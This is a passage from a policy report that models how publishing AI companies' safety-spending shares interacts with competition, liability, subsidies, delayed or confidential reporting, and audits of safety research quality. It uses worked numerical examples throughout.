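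*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (July 2026) studied something closer to safety effort itself. Players chose between safe and unsafe development, and their choices depended on what their opponent had done before. Players who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. This suggests that publishing safety effort could spread good or bad behaviour, depending on what companies see. A board that learns its rivals spend 3% on safety may decide that its own 6% is generous, especially if its latest model is losing customers.

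A game is weak evidence about how boards behave, and *Safety Not Guaranteed*, which models competition between states, reaches a more hopeful conclusion about laggards. In that model, a laggard waits until it has caught up before using a risky technology if the rivalry is only moderate or the laggard isn't very capable. Still, the risk that companies copy the least careful company seems more serious than the risk that a safety share reveals capabilities. A legal minimum would limit how far companies could cut safety spending to match each other, though India's spending rule suggests that the most generous companies might still cut back towards the minimum.

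### Harm to people who own no shares

In the model at the start of this report, disclosure raises safety spending, s, from about 0.20 to 1, the best amount for the owners. Their benefit, 2√s, leaves out everyone else. Suppose society as a whole, owners included, gains three times as much, or 6√s. The next unit of spending is then worth 3/√s to society. This equals its cost of 1 at s = 9, the best amount for society. Disclosure covers only about a tenth of the distance from 0.20 to 9.

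Disclosure does better when measured by benefits rather than spending, because the first units of spending prevent the most harm. Society's gain after costs is 2.47 without disclosure, when spending is 0.20. It rises to 5 with disclosure, when spending is 1, and would be 9 at the best spending level, which is also 9. Disclosure therefore achieves about 39% of the possible improvement. If society gains ten times as much as the owners, the best spending level is 100, and disclosure achieves only about 11% of the possible improvement.

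Nobody knows the right multiple for AI, but it could be large, because shareholders can't lose more than their shares are worth. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) treats the danger to others as a separate part of the racing problem, alongside discounting the future and competing to get ahead of rivals. Publishing a safety share doesn't make a company pay for the danger it creates for others.

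Liability could do that. Suppose the law made owners bear the whole harm, so that their own benefit from safety rose to 6√s. If spending stayed hidden, the manager would still stop where the next unit was worth 2.25, which is now at s = 1.78. The four combinations are:

| | Investors can't see spending | Investors can see spending |
|---|---|---|
| Owners bear only their own losses | 0.20 | 1 |
| Owners bear everyone's losses | 1.78 | 9 |

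Disclosure multiplies spending by about five in either row, and liability multiplies it by nine in either column, so each adds much more spending when the other is in place. Even a company that pays for all the harm it does will cut safety work to improve this quarter's results if nobody can see the cut.

In practice, liability can't go this far, because a catastrophe could bankrupt the company long before it had paid for the damage, and Anthropic has warned that insurers might not be able to cover it either. A government could instead pay two-thirds of the cost of safety work. In the model, this subsidy would also bring visible spending to 9, but it would give companies a strong reason to label other work as safety work.

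Disclosure could do harm here if people mistook 1 for 9. A fivefold rise in the safety share would look like a great success, and lawmakers might see no need for liability or a minimum. There is no evidence yet that this has happened with AI. But reporting rules are easier to pass than rules that cost companies a lot of money, so lawmakers will be strongly tempted to stop at disclosure.

### Reporting with fewer side effects

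A company could report its safety resources only to a regulator. Rivals then wouldn't see the figures, and the company couldn't use them to impress customers or recruits. The regulator could also ask about work that the figures don't measure, such as a month spent reading transcripts. But investors wouldn't see the spending, so a confidential report works best if the company also publishes the share of its resources that goes to safety.

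Companies can also protect sensitive information by publishing it later. Much of what Anthropic redacted from METR's report might be harmless in two years, when rivals have moved on. But a long delay defeats the purpose of publishing a safety share. If a manager's pay depends on this year's stock price, a figure published two years later won't discourage them from cutting safety spending now.

Delay also makes it harder for companies to slow down together. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two companies that would both earn more by keeping pace with safety research than by racing. Each sees the other's progress only after a delay, so either could secretly speed up and build a lead before its rival responded. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators could shorten the delay.

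Their formula gives the longest lag at which both companies still keep to the slower pace. In one example, safety research advances at half the companies' top speed, and a year at top speed raises a company's profits by 65% and lowers its rival's by 26%. The companies discount future profits at 30% a year. If getting ahead of safety research brings disaster at a rate of 11% a year, the longest workable lag is about four months. At 15% it is about 22 months. Below 10% the companies race even with a very short lag, and from 25% upwards they can keep to the slower pace however long the lag is. The inputs are invented, but the example shows why the acceptable lag depends on how much danger the companies themselves see. In such an arrangement, disclosing the full division of compute would help more than disclosing only the safety share, because it shows whether a rival is cutting back on capabilities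 research.

Companies could also publish safety results alongside spending, which would reduce the incentive to spend for show by letting outsiders see what the spending achieves. Suppose one company gives safety 10% of its research compute, and outside testers get past its safeguards in 20 of 100 attempts. Another gives safety 5%, and the same testers succeed in 4 of 100. A reader who saw only the compute shares would wrongly prefer the first company, at least on this kind of risk. Results can also mislead, because a company can train its models to pass a known test, and some safety scores improve simply because models become more capable. Testers should therefore change their methods and keep some of them secret.

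Finally, auditors could assess the quality of safety work as well as its quantity. They could take a random sample of projects and ask what the researchers hoped to learn, whether the experiment could have shown it, and whether any result would have changed a decision about a model. Rerunning a test on ten times as many prompts, for example, usually wouldn't change a decision. Job logs don't show projects that never ran, so auditors could also ask safety staff which projects they had wanted to do but couldn't.

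Holmstrom and Milgrom's reasoning implies that tying executives' bonuses to the safety share would give executives an even stronger reason to favour work that uses a lot of chips. A board that wants good safety research might do better to publish the share and leave it out of the bonus formula. Tying bonuses to ratings of research quality could be safer, but competent reviewers may disagree about the same experiment, and an executive whose pay depends on the rating will want a say in choosing the reviewer.
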